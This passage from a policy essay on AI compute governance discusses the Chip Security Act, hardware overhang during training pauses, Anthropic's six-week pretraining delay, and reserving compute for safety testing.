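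In early December the bill came close to passing. Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text on 8 December and that the House could vote that week. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) confirms that the text includes the Chip Security Act and cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass it within days. It was not yet law on 8 December, and negotiators may have changed the committee's terms.

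The chip industry has been inconsistent about whether it can meet the requirements. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing. Cost shouldn't be an obstacle, at least for Nvidia. CSIS gives estimates of less than $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, though companies would also have to pay for audits and compliance staff.

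Supporters argue that the government could safely approve more exports if it knew where the chips were. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* estimates that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) says that Amodei also supports the three bills, although his company, Anthropic, would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. CSIS worries that foreign customers will distrust chips that report their location and buy from someone else. Chinese regulators had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip.

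The bill would do little to reveal American developers' stockpiles, because the committee's version covers only chips exported to foreign countries or moved within them, and most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Overseeing chips in the United States would take a separate law or a voluntary scheme like Larsen and Dean's.

### Hardware overhang

If developers stop training new models but keep receiving chips, they can start a much larger training run when the pause ends. This build-up is called a hardware overhang. If a developer's compute grows by a factor of g each year and the pause lasts t years, the next run can be g^t times as large as the last one before the pause, assuming it takes the same time and uses the same share of the machines. At 2.2-fold growth, a pause of half a year gives:

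2.2^0.5 ≈ 1.48

The next run can therefore be about 1.5 times as large. A pause of six weeks would give only about 1.1.

The developer would have had the same chips on that date without a pause, so the overhang doesn't put it ahead of its original schedule. The danger is that its training compute increases in one large step. Without the pause, it might have trained a model with 1.22 times the compute after three months and learned from that model's faults before training a larger one. But the pause gives safety researchers six months they wouldn't otherwise have had before the larger model arrived.

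Unused computing hours don't add to the overhang. Only the extra chips do, and whether they are available afterwards depends on what else happens.

| During a half-year pause | Next run compared with the last |
|---|---|
| New chips arrive and wait for training to resume | 1.48 |
| New chips arrive, and better software also raises output per chip by half a year's progress | Equivalent to 1.82 |
| All the new chips go to customers who can't give them up | 1.00 |
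| Chip production stops | 0.97 |
| Production stops, but the developer has stored chips equal to a fifth of its installed base | 1.17 |

The second row assumes software raises the output of each chip by 50 percent a year, and the last two assume 5 percent of chips fail each year. The last row also assumes the developer has the power to run its stored chips. A stockpile can therefore produce an overhang even if a government stops both training and chip production, so an agreement to stop production would need to cover stored chips too.

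Moving machines to other work doesn't necessarily remove the overhang. In Larsen and Dean's example, a developer goes from using 64 percent of its compute to make AI more capable to using 19 percent, and gives most of the freed compute to customers. If the limit ended suddenly, the developer could in principle move everything back and more than triple its research compute within days, but it would have to break contracts or turn customers away, which would slow the move. A government could also slow it by raising the limit in stages.

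### Anthropic's delayed training run

The AI Futures Project uses "pacing the frontier" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed. Anthropic provided a small test of this in November 2026, when it postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei said in the announcement that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*.

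Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the delay applies only to pretraining and that Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The project expects a larger effect from Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait before it uses each new model for capabilities research. It estimates that keeping to that wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

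The paragraph announcing the delay doesn't mention how Anthropic will use the accelerators meant for the run until January. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic would use them for further training of models it had already pretrained. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is keeping any chips back, so the delay is poor evidence on hardware overhang. After an earlier change of pace at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". A published and audited breakdown of computing use would have answered the commenter's question.

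In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would prefer to pause research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Large stockpiles would make such a deal harder to reach, because each side would need to know how many chips the other had in storage.

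### Compute reserved for safety work

Spare compute could also help make AI safer. Amodei has proposed that government agencies, or outside organisations they license, should have to test frontier models. The testers would need a lot of compute at short notice, since nobody knows far in advance exactly when a model will be ready. If a test took 5,000 B200s for two weeks, renting them at the $8.92 an hour each quoted in early December would cost about $15 million. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but in a shortage the testers might not find enough machines to rent. If the developer lent its own, each extra day of testing would take capacity from its customers, so it would have a reason to keep the tests short.

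A permanent reserve would avoid this conflict. Between tests, safety researchers could use the machines for experiments that can be stopped at short notice. During a large cyberattack, the same machines could run models that find and repair flaws in software.

In Larsen and Dean's example, research that doesn't make AI more capable, which includes safety research, rises from 4 percent of the developer's compute to 11 percent. For a developer of OpenAI's size at the end of 2025, the increase would be about 120,000 H100-equivalents. Safety researchers might struggle to use that much at first because they would also need more people. Anthropic is moving over 100 technical employees to projects that include alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

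The main weakness of reserving chips for safety work is that the same chips can train a more powerful model. A developer that fell behind a competitor could reassign them overnight, much as OpenAI took compute from research in 2025 to keep its image generator running. Regular audits would reveal the change, but perhaps only weeks later. It would be safer for a public laboratory or an independent testing organisation to control the chips, with published rules on who can use them, so that the reserve doesn't become another powerful institution's private supply of compute.
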